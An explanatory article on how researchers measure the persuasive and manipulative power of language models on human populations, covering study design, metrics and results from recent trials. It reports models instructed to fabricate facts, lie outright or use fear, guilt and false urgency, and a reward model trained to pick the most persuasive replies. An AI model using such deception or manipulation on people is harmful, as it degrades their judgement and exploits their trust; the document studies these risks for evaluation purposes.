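# How the persuasiveness of language models is tested on populations: average users, vulnerable groups and the limits of measurement

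## What does a population-level persuasion test measure?

In a population-level persuasion test, researchers expose a defined group of people to the output of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and compare their subsequent beliefs or actions with those of a similar, unexposed group. AI companies, government institutes and universities run these tests to learn how much influence a model could have over groups such as voters or investors. As recently as 2021, *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues) described attempts to measure manipulation by AI as still at an early stage, and added that nobody had yet investigated the matter for language agents, meaning systems that act only by producing text.

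*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual pattern. The researchers asked paid online participants to rate their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a text conversation with one of three randomly assigned partners: an AI model arguing for the stance, a human arguing for it, or a chatbot that kept to a neutral, non-political subject. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether a human or a machine was writing to them. Afterwards, everyone rated the stance again. In the first two studies, average agreement was 13.9 percentage points (pp, here points on the 0–100 scale) higher after a conversation with the persuasive AI than after the neutral chat.

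What kind of influence produced those 13.9 points, and in whom, the figure leaves open.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) classifies the ways one party can influence another, and later tests at Google DeepMind build on this scheme. It defines persuasion as influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person can, at least theoretically, resist. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a type of manipulation. Coercion does not count as persuasion because it uses "irresistible incentives" such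 as an imminent threat of bodily harm.

The qualifier "theoretically" means that a sales pitch counts as persuasion because people can generally turn sales pitches down, even if one exhausted customer could not have done so on a particular evening. Whether anyone could show that the customer was unable to refuse is a separate and much harder problem.

Philosophers dispute most of these borders. El-Sayed and colleagues call their position intermediate, because some writers count force and threats as persuasion while others reserve the word for reasoned argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) divides most accounts of manipulation into three rough families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. For example, if manipulation has to be covert, nagging and guilt trips don't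 count, because people almost always notice them. Kenton and colleagues accepted any of the three as sufficient, provided that the person's response benefits the AI system, and conceded that this definition may be too broad. The line between manipulation and coercion is also unclear in El-Sayed and colleagues' scheme. Their list of manipulative strategies includes threats, such as a chatbot's threat to end the conversation, so the difference is mostly how hard the threat is to resist.

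A 0–100 agreement scale measures how far a person's stated opinion moves, but not why it moves. Suppose a landlord's agreement with rent control rises from 40 to 60 during a chat with a model. The model may have cited a genuine statistic, invented one, or made her feel guilty about her tenants. She may also have moved the slider just to end the conversation because the model kept pressing the subject. The researchers would record the same 20-point increase in each case.

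There is little scope for coercion in these experiments because the chatbot has no power over participants, who can usually leave. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, they could end the conversation after the second exchange. Coercion would matter more in trials that measure actions, because a credible threat can make someone sign a petition without changing their opinion. A trial that counts signatures, such as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), would count that signature like any other.

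The distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is always ambiguous. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that it is hard to sustain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) set out specifically to study manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, but still named their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant's change of mind may reflect both manipulative and legitimate cues.

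Asking participants whether they were deceived does not solve the problem either. Hackenburg and colleagues checked every persuader's messages with an automated fact-checker. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasive impact. A persuader's share of false claims was almost unrelated to participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). People misled by false claims mostly did not know it. To assess manipulation, researchers therefore have to examine the transcripts as well as the ratings.

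### From one person's change to an average effect

A persuasion test needs a control group because people's ratings shift a little when they answer the same question twice, even without persuasion. They have had time to think, or they click a slightly different spot on the scale. The control group's ratings shift too, so comparing the changes in the two groups removes the shift they have in common.

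The comparison is fair only if the groups were alike to begin with, so researchers assign participants at random. If participants could choose between a political argument and a chat about something harmless, people who were curious or already wavering might choose the argument. Random assignment makes large groups similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from what happened after assignment.

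Researchers can randomise several things at once. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an August 2025 survey that first randomly assigned participants to one of two issues. Those assigned to immigration were then randomly assigned to watch an unrelated video, watch a short video of a human advocate, or talk with one of four chatbot models. This design allows researchers to compare the chatbots with the unrelated video, with the human advocate, and with one another.

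The quantity that comes out is the average treatment effect:

*average treatment effect = mean outcome of the people exposed to the persuasive model − mean outcome of the control group*

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion this way across 19 models available by May 2025. The outcome in the formula is the final rating alone. Adjusting for the first rating makes the estimate more precise.

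A test cannot measure the effect of persuasion on a single person. Suppose Y(1) is the rating a participant would give after the persuasive conversation and Y(0) is the rating the same participant would give after the neutral one. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of these ratings ever exists. If the landlord went from 40 to 60, the effect on her is 20 points only if she would have stayed at 40 without the argument. If she would have drifted to 50 anyway, it is 10. Giving her both conversations would not help, because the first would have changed her before the second began. A test can still estimate the average effect across a group. The treated half's average shows roughly what the whole group would have averaged with the persuasion, and the control half's average shows roughly what it would have averaged without it. The difference between the two estimates the average of the individual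 effects.

This is why persuasion tests concern populations, and it also limits what we can learn from the average. An average effect of about 14 points could result from everybody moving 14 points, from a fifth of the people moving 70 points while the rest stay where they were, or from many people moving toward the position argued for while some move away from it. These cases differ greatly for someone worried about harm.

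A subgroup effect is the same subtraction done within one part of the population, such as people over 70 or people who initially opposed the policy. It shows some of the variation that is lost in the average. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 pp among all participants and 15.2 pp among those who had initially disagreed with the stance. A characteristic that the effect varies with, such as starting opinion, is called a moderator.

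An average can hide a large effect on a small group. If 5 per cent of a population move by 40 points and the other 95 per cent by 8, the average treatment effect is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 8 = 9.6 points, only 1.6 points higher than it would be without the susceptible group.

Subgroup results need more caution than the overall average. The groups are smaller, so the estimates are noisier. Researchers must also define the groups using information recorded before the conversation. The petition study, for instance, used people's earlier answers to separate those who already supported the cause from everyone else. If researchers instead grouped people afterwards by how convincing they had found the model, the persuasion would affect who ended up in each group, and the benefit of randomisation would be lost.

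Differences between subgroups are harder to interpret because participants are randomly assigned to talk to the model, but not to be old, lonely or opposed to the policy. A larger effect among older people may be due to something else that tends to come with age. It can also result from the scale. On a 100-point scale, someone who starts at 80 can rise only 20 points, while someone who starts at 20 can rise 80. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility about their own finding that AI's lead over human persuaders was widest among people who had agreed least at the start.

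### Target population and sample

An election authority worried about a campaign would want to know the effect on all adults. A company about to release a companion chatbot would be more interested in the effect on its actual users, who choose their own topics and may come back every day. Vulnerable groups are people who are more likely than most to be persuaded against their interests, or to be badly harmed if they are. Someone concerned with such a group needs an estimate for that group, because the average for all adults may not describe it well.

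Participants in these experiments are usually paid workers from online platforms. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, a research recruitment website, and paid them about £12 an hour. They admitted only adults fluent in English and excluded anyone who failed an automated engagement check. In the 2025 experiments, participants also had to pass a short writing test to take part. These are sensible precautions against careless answers, but they exclude children by design and probably many people who are confused, unwell or barely literate, which is a problem if the test is meant to measure susceptibility.

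Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups comparable with each other, but it does not ensure that the sample resembles the population of interest. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would never sign up for such conversations may respond differently. Researchers can reweight a sample to match a country's mix of ages or political views, but they cannot adjust for traits they did not record.

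Akbulut and colleagues found direct evidence that the choice of population changes the result of a persuasion test. They ran the same basic design with 10,101 crowd workers in the UK, the US and India. Outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries. On public policy and health, Indian participants were more ready to commit to an action but less likely to strengthen a belief they already leaned towards. Applying the UK average to India would therefore have underestimated the first effect and overestimated the second.

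### Efficacy and propensity

The discussion so far has been about efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change after exposure to the model. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish it from propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. This distinction rests on one that El-Sayed and colleagues draw between two harms. Manipulation can wrong a person simply by bypassing their judgement, and it can also leave them worse off. Counting manipulative messages helps assess the first harm, and measuring changes in belief or behaviour helps assess the second.

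Akbulut and colleagues tested whether a model that uses manipulative techniques more often also shifts opinions more often. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning the participant over to a policy, under two sets of instructions. In one condition, they told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. A second AI model then searched the public-policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Participants' opinions on policy shifted about as often in both conditions, with no significant difference, and in both they shifted more often than among people who had only read one-sided information cards.

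Beliefs changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned some other group. These correlations were not corrected for the number of comparisons, and the direction of cause is uncertain, since a model may well appeal to guilt because the participant is already resisting. The comparison between the two instructions is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to them. It supports the researchers' conclusion that neither measure can substitute for the other, at least for this model and these topics.

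Most persuasion trials measure only efficacy, meaning what a model can achieve when it is told to persuade. Propensity, meaning how often a model would try to persuade without being told to, also cannot be measured entirely without people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the model used manipulative techniques more often under both instructions, probably because simulated people converse differently from real ones.

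## How is a persuasion trial run and scored?

Most trials follow the same order: recruitment, a first rating, random assignment, a persuasive message or conversation (or a control condition) and a second rating. Many add a behavioural task, such as an invitation to sign a petition. Researchers then explain what the experiment was really about (the debriefing), and in some trials they contact participants again weeks or months later. Each step can distort the result, and random assignment protects against only some of the distortions.

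### From recruitment to follow-up

The main risk in recruitment is a sample that does not resemble the population of interest. Reliance on paid online workers is the obvious cause, but scheduling and repeat participation matter too. For their 2026 comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues needed participants and human persuaders online at the same time, so they opened the study for only four hours a day. Many participants also returned for further sessions on other issues, and repeat participants may respond differently from newcomers. The researchers found that AI's lead over humans also held in first sessions. Language also narrows most samples. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) is an exception, since its experiments took place entirely in Hebrew.

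The first rating shows where each person starts. People who already agree have little room to move up the scale (a ceiling effect), so a highly persuasive model will look weak if the sample is full of them. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore picked ten issues with moderate public support for the first round of their 2025 experiments.

Asking for a first rating can also affect the second. Participants may work out what the experiment is about, or stick to their original answer to look consistent. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, which re-examines this problem, describes an influential 2021 study in which Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found that a first rating made estimates more precise without biasing the average effect. Some researchers ask for a rating after every message, as in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026). This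 can show when a participant's opinion changed during the conversation, but it also reminds them up to ten times what the researchers are measuring.

Random assignment can fail if some people never receive their assigned treatment. In the 2026 study, chatbots were always available but human persuaders sometimes were not, so participants assigned to a human more often went without a partner. If impatient people gave up waiting, the human persuaders would have faced a more patient audience than the chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues report that neither the missed matches nor the longer waits changed AI's advantage.

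Participants also receive different amounts of persuasion. In that study, they could leave after two exchanges or stay for ten. Comparing those who stayed with those who left would bring back the self-selection that random assignment is supposed to remove, because people who find an argument convincing may well be the ones who keep talking. It is safer to keep everyone in the analysis, including people who barely took part.

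At the second rating, participants may guess the experiment's purpose and give the answer they think the researchers want, a bias called a demand effect. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five existing experimental designs with more than 12,000 people and randomly varied what participants knew about the researchers' intentions. This information did not change the treatment effects, and even paying people to give the expected answers did not consistently produce demand effects.

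The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays a less comforting explanation from the researcher Sood: participants may have ignored the hint because they were not reading carefully. Inattention causes a different error, making a trial underestimate persuasion, because an argument that people only skim is unlikely to persuade them.

de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the evidence from experimental economics and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. Chatbot trials are probably a harder case. A participant who has just spent 14 minutes with a chatbot that argues for one policy hardly needs a hint about the purpose. Akbulut and colleagues partly disguised theirs by telling participants in the finance and health trials that they were testing a new AI platform.

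Some participants leave before the second rating. This biases the result if more people, or different kinds of people, leave one group than the other. Suppose a trial tests a chatbot that argues for charging drivers to enter a city centre. The chatbot has no effect, and both groups of 100 people would average 50 out of 100 if everyone stayed. But ten irritated drivers in the chatbot group, who would each have given the charge a 20, quit before the second rating. The remaining 90 people average 53.3, so the trial shows a false effect of 3.3 points.

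In the 2026 study, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants who had found a partner gave no final answer, and in two of the four experiments the rate differed between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore calculated Lee bounds. The method trims the group that kept more of its participants until both groups have lost the same share. Researchers discard that group's highest ratings to get a worst case, then repeat the calculation discarding its lowest ratings instead to get a best case. AI still beat the human persuaders in the worst case. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues instead assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and their key results held.

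Giving a higher rating takes no effort, so some trials add a behavioural task. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* counted participants as having signed a petition only if they opened a separate website, entered their full name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

Akbulut and colleagues used invented non-profits and an anonymous petition, and forbade participants to leave the browser window, since they might otherwise have looked the organisations up. They offered each person a petition that matched their final opinion, so someone who ended up against a policy saw a petition against it. A signature counted as a success for the model only if it supported the side the model had argued for. Fictitious organisations spare people real consequences, but an anonymous signature is easier to give than one with a name and email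 address.

A trial that omits the task cannot use its ratings to infer what people would do. In the petition study, researchers compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a combination raised support for a petition and how many signatures it produced. The tasks also involve only small commitments, so a trial can show that a model gets people to sign a petition or give up part of a small bonus without showing that it could get them to change their vote or move their savings.

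Debriefing comes after these measurements because it could undo the effect being measured. It matters most when researchers have misled people. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, the instructions allowed the AI persuader to lie outright, on the grounds that participants had signed a waiver and would receive a full debriefing. If people learn on the day that a chatbot was trying to persuade them, some may discount what it told them, and any later follow-up will then measure the combined effect of the persuasion and the debriefing.

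A trial needs a follow-up to distinguish a lasting change of mind from one that fades within weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained one month after a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the 2026 study, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points after five to ten months. Drop-out can also bias a follow-up, because people who answer a second invitation may differ from those who ignore it. About two-thirds of the participants in the three opinion experiments of 2026 returned. People who had talked to an AI returned at about the same rate as people who had talked to a human, so unequal return is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups.

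Hackenburg and colleagues also use the follow-up as evidence against demand effects. They argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants merely saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is a good argument for the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 points may have been real changes of mind that wore off, or some may have been politeness, and the follow-up cannot distinguish the two.

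### Choosing a control group

Suppose people who talk to the chatbot about the road charge end up at an average of 60. The average is 48 for people who receive nothing, 49 for people who chat with a bot about gardening, 55 for people who read a leaflet in favour of the charge, and 57 for people who talk to a human campaigner. The chatbot's effect is then 12, 11, 5 or 3 points, depending on the control group. All four figures are correct, but each compares the chatbot with a different alternative.

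Comparison with a control group that receives nothing measures the total effect of the encounter. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had some participants take a quiz alone, while others took it with a human or an AI in a chat window who pushed them towards a right or wrong answer. The difference between the groups includes everything that comes with a conversation, such as extra time spent on the question. Giving the control group a neutral chat removes much of this. If both groups talk to a chatbot, novelty, tiredness or a pleasant mood should affect both, and the remaining difference is the effect of arguing about the subject.

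Researchers compare conversations with static text to measure what a conversation adds to one-sided information. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further than a 200-word message by the same model. The result depends heavily on the text. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group turned over cards that favoured one side. In the health trial, the cards were presented as reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model looked least effective on health. When the researchers had not told the model to use manipulative techniques, it strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did, though it may still have had some influence.

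Using a human persuader as the control shows whether it matters that a machine does the persuading. The result depends on who the human is and how hard they try. Liu and colleagues gave their human persuaders a financial incentive to succeed, because unmotivated people would make any AI look persuasive. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI led randomly chosen online workers by 8.2 percentage points but elite debaters by only 4.6.

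Using several controls in one trial lets researchers divide an effect into parts. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an online shopping experiment in which 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored product when it appeared in ordinary search results. With a chatbot that only placed sponsored products first, 26.8% chose one, and with a chatbot that actively promoted them, 61.2% did. Of the total increase of 38.8 points, the move from search to chat accounted for 4.4 and active persuasion for the other 34.4. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* compares human and AI persuaders in both single messages and live conversations, so researchers can see whether conversation helps one kind of persuader more than the other.

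### Percentage points, odds ratios and persuasion rates

The simplest score is the average treatment effect, or mean shift, in percentage points (pp), such as the 11 pp difference between the persuasive chat about the road charge and the chat about gardening. Researchers score actions in the same way, so if 10% of the control group and 20% of the exposed group sign a petition, the effect is 10 pp.

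Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios instead. The odds of an action are the number of people who take it divided by the number who do not. If 10% of the control group sign, the odds are 10/90, or 0.11. If 20% sign after exposure, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, which is 2.25 when calculated from the unrounded odds. The share of people who signed only doubled, but the ratio is easily misread as meaning that 2.25 times as many people signed. The discrepancy is larger when the action is common. An increase from 50% to 75% gives an odds ratio of 3, although only 1.5 times as many people acted.

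Readers can also tell little from an odds ratio about how many people were affected unless they know the control group's rate. A ratio of 2.25 could mean an increase from 1% to 2.2% or from 50% to 69%. In a city of a million adults, the first increase would be about 12,000 extra people and the second about 190,000.

Economists often use a third score, the persuasion rate. It estimates what share of the people who received a message, and were not already convinced, changed their behaviour because of it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, give the formula, here as a proportion:

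*f = (yT − yC) / [(eT − eC)(1 − y0)]*

In this formula, *f* is the persuasion rate. *yT* and *yC* are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action, and *eT* and *eC* are the shares of each group who receive the message. *y0* is the share who would act if nobody received the message. When researchers cannot observe *y0*, they use *yC* instead.

Suppose everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group receives a chat, after which 46% of the treatment group and 40% of the control group support the road charge. The persuasion rate is 0.06 / (1 × 0.60), or 10%, because six people in every hundred changed sides, out of the sixty who did not already support the charge.

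The formula was designed for leaflets and broadcasts, which many people in the treatment group never see. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the treatment group received it, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.20), or 50%. In a chatbot trial, nearly everyone in the treatment group has the conversation, so dividing by the share reached usually makes little difference.

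When only some of the treatment group see the message, the formula assumes that they are a random sample of the group, and its answer can be wrong if they are not. Suppose only half the group read a leaflet about the road charge, and support again rises from 40% to 46%. The formula gives 20%. But if mainly sceptics read it, so that only 20% of readers supported the charge beforehand, then 12 of every 100 readers changed their minds out of the 80 who could have, and the rate is 15%. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* formally analyses the usual measure and concludes that it often overstates the true rate.

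The three scores can rank the same results differently. These invented trials all assume full exposure:

| Acting in the control group | Acting after exposure | Difference | Odds ratio | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10 pp | 2.25 | 11% |
| 40% | 46% | 6 pp | 1.28 | 10% |
| 90% | 94% | 4 pp | 1.74 | 40% |

The last trial has the smallest difference and by far the highest persuasion rate, because only one person in ten was left to persuade. The difference is the most useful figure for estimating how many votes a campaign might gain, while the persuasion rate is more useful for judging how well the message works on people who do not yet agree.

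Liu and colleagues use a compliance rate, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the persuader's answer. Compliance was 88.6% when the AI argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for a wrong one. The rate alone is a weak measure of persuasion, since many participants would have known the right answer anyway. Comparing the AI with human persuaders is more useful. The AI's compliance rate was 3.5 points higher than theirs when both argued for right answers and 10.3 points higher when both argued for wrong ones.

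### Many small changes or a few large ones

The number of people who change sides can differ widely between trials with the same average effect. Suppose three trials each expose 100 people to a chatbot, and nobody's rating would have changed without it. In the first, everyone moves from 45 to 55. In the second, 20 people move from 45 to 95 and the other 80 don't move. In the third, everyone moves from 20 to 30. The mean shift is 10 pp in each trial, but the number of people who cross the midpoint of the scale, from opposition to support, is 100, 20 and 0 respectively.

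Akbulut and colleagues count crossings of the scale's midpoint, which they call belief flips. Under their definition, a participant who goes from 49 to 51 in the direction the model argued for has flipped, while one who goes from 5 to 45 has not. Both flips and the mean shift are worth reporting, because a count of flips leaves out large movements that stop short of the midpoint, and the mean shift doesn't show how many people changed sides.

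Researchers can get some idea of how an effect is distributed across people by comparing the spread of final ratings in the two groups. If everyone moves by the same amount, the treated group's ratings shift but stay as spread out as the control group's. If a few people move a long way, the spread usually changes. But equal spreads do not prove that everyone moved equally, because some people may have moved up and others down in a way that left the spread unchanged.

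Small changes in many people may be the normal pattern. Coppock (2019) claims in *Persuasion in Parallel* that everyone updates in the same direction and by about the same amount in response to persuasive information. If this holds for chatbots, the average effect describes most people fairly well. However, the 2025 chatbot experiments found larger effects among people who initially disagreed. This is evidence against a strict version of the claim, although ceiling effects may account for part of the difference.

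### Anthropic's 2024 study

In April 2024 the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, by Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues. They compared five of the company's models, from the small Claude Instant 1.2 to Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable. They chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have settled views, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. Each topic had one supporting and one opposing claim, for a total of 56.

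Three participants wrote arguments of about 250 words for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. The models wrote arguments of the same length under four different prompts, one of which allowed them to make up facts and sources. To score an argument, the researchers asked people to rate their support for the claim from 1 to 7, read the argument and rate the claim again. Three people did this for each argument, and its score was the average change in their ratings. In total, 3,832 people took part.

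Newer models scored higher than older ones of the same class. The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over those of Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant. That could mean the two were equally persuasive, or that the study was too imprecise to detect a modest difference. Most readers either kept their rating or raised it by one point. The prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments overall.

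As a control, the researchers showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the temperature at which water freezes. Opinions barely changed, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the control had worked. But the control was weak, because people already know the freezing point of water and have no reason to change their answer, while their rating of a space policy they first considered moments earlier may well change even without an argument. A group that rated the same policies twice without reading an argument would have measured that change.

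Anthropic acknowledged most of the study's other limits. Participants read a single argument and could not reply to it. The human writers were not experts in persuasion, and the topics and language suited an American audience. Some participants may have stuck close to their first rating, which would make the effect look too small, while others may have reported a change because they thought the researchers expected one. The study also did not measure participants' actions, and it had no follow-up to show whether the changes lasted.

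Later trials dealt with many of these problems. Researchers used conversations instead of single texts. They also replaced the arguments about freezing water with neutral chats, after which participants rated the same issue that the persuasive group had discussed. They brought in champion debaters and professional fundraisers, measured petition signatures and donations, and contacted participants again months later. Ratings from 0 to 100 also let people report smaller changes than a seven-point scale does.

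The 2024 test found that a model was more persuasive when it was allowed to lie, but a later test did not find the same effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information in 2025, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive than when they told it simply to provide facts and evidence. The two tests used different models, topics and formats, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but the later result makes it doubtful that the 2024 effect is general.

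## How far do current models move the average participant?

In recent trials, a single conversation with a model that researchers had told to persuade raised participants' average agreement by roughly 9 to 14 points on a 0–100 scale. Months later, most of that change had disappeared. Effects on what people did with their money were less consistent than effects on their opinions.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these trials, collecting 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Some people took part more than once. In each conversation, a participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect across everything the researchers tried, including small models and instructions that worked badly, was 9.4 pp. The March 2025 version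 of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a larger effect of 11.8 pp.

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 percentage points, which is higher than the 2025 average. Better models may be one reason, but the researchers also gave every model the instructions that had worked best in 2025, the conversations lasted longer, and champion debaters had picked the issues on which they expected to be most persuasive.

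### What makes a model more persuasive?

Larger models, as measured by the computation used to train them, tend to be somewhat more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times more computation adds 1.59 pp to the effect, with a 95% interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.07 to 2.13. Among models that companies had finished training themselves, however, size had no clear relation to persuasiveness (0.32 pp, interval −1.18 to 1.85).

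A likely reason is post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a product. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 pp in a direct comparison, more than the 3.2 pp the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

They also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, which predicted how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of two openly available Llama models by 2.3 pp, from a baseline of 7.3 pp. The smaller of the two became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group without a large company's resources could probably build a persuasive model of its own. Proprietary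 models gained only 0.6 pp on average.

Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average (0.22 to 0.64), less than many people had feared, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, in some experiments together with details such as age and party. The result applies to political arguments in a short first conversation. The experiments did not cover companion chatbots that can draw on months of private conversation.

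The instructions given to the models made more difference. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or simply to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for the simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible (a difference of 2.29 pp in the combined analysis, interval 1.84 to 2.75). Appeals to moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, both did worse than the simple instruction.

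Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), with experiments in the US, Canada and Poland using 12 models. In some conversations, they forbade the AI to use facts and evidence. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the models persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

This may not hold for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* describes two experiments, with 19,145 participants and seven models, that reused the fact-based instruction from 2025 word for word. The researchers found no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. The fact-based instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, and GPT-5 showed a similar drop. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it, but the differences could be due to chance.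 The researchers also criticize the test by Lin and colleagues, because forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general.

The same researchers then had an AI model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Opinions moved further when the chatbot urged a concrete action, such as calling a state representative. Citing sources and numbers had no clear relation to opinion change. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may well suggest calling a representative because the participant already sounds convinced. The drop with GPT-4.1 is better evidence because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, so I would treat "facts persuade best" as a finding about particular models.

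### How do models compare with human persuaders?

In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, all communicating by text. They measured each effect against a neutral conversation with a chatbot. The table gives average effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
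| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they saw how far each of their past conversations had moved the participant and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but the debaters' persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which could be chance (−0.5 to 2.5).

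The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and limited its messages to about the same length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 pp, −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

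The restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so this experiment can't show which of them mattered. The slower pace may also have given participants time to think of counterarguments. But given the same time and space as a good debater, the AI was about as persuasive as one, which makes it less likely that the AI wins because it is better at choosing what to say. Spoken conversation would also limit how much an AI can say, so its advantage may be smaller there, though people may differ in how they respond to a voice.

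Campaign adverts are a more practical comparison for judging election risks. In the first experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the lower rate charged to state residents. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbots raised the share of people supporting the policy by 20.3 points (about 18.5 to 22.1), while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points (about 11.0 to 16.0).

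On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the human video with a blank page, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate the video's effect at 5.9 points, after adjusting for differences between the two samples. This comparison is weaker evidence than one made within a single experiment.

The adverts lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation ran to seven exchanges, with over 600 words from the chatbot. A campaign choosing between the two would care about the total effect, which is larger for the chatbot if people agree to talk to it. The result does not show that chatbots are more persuasive per minute than video.

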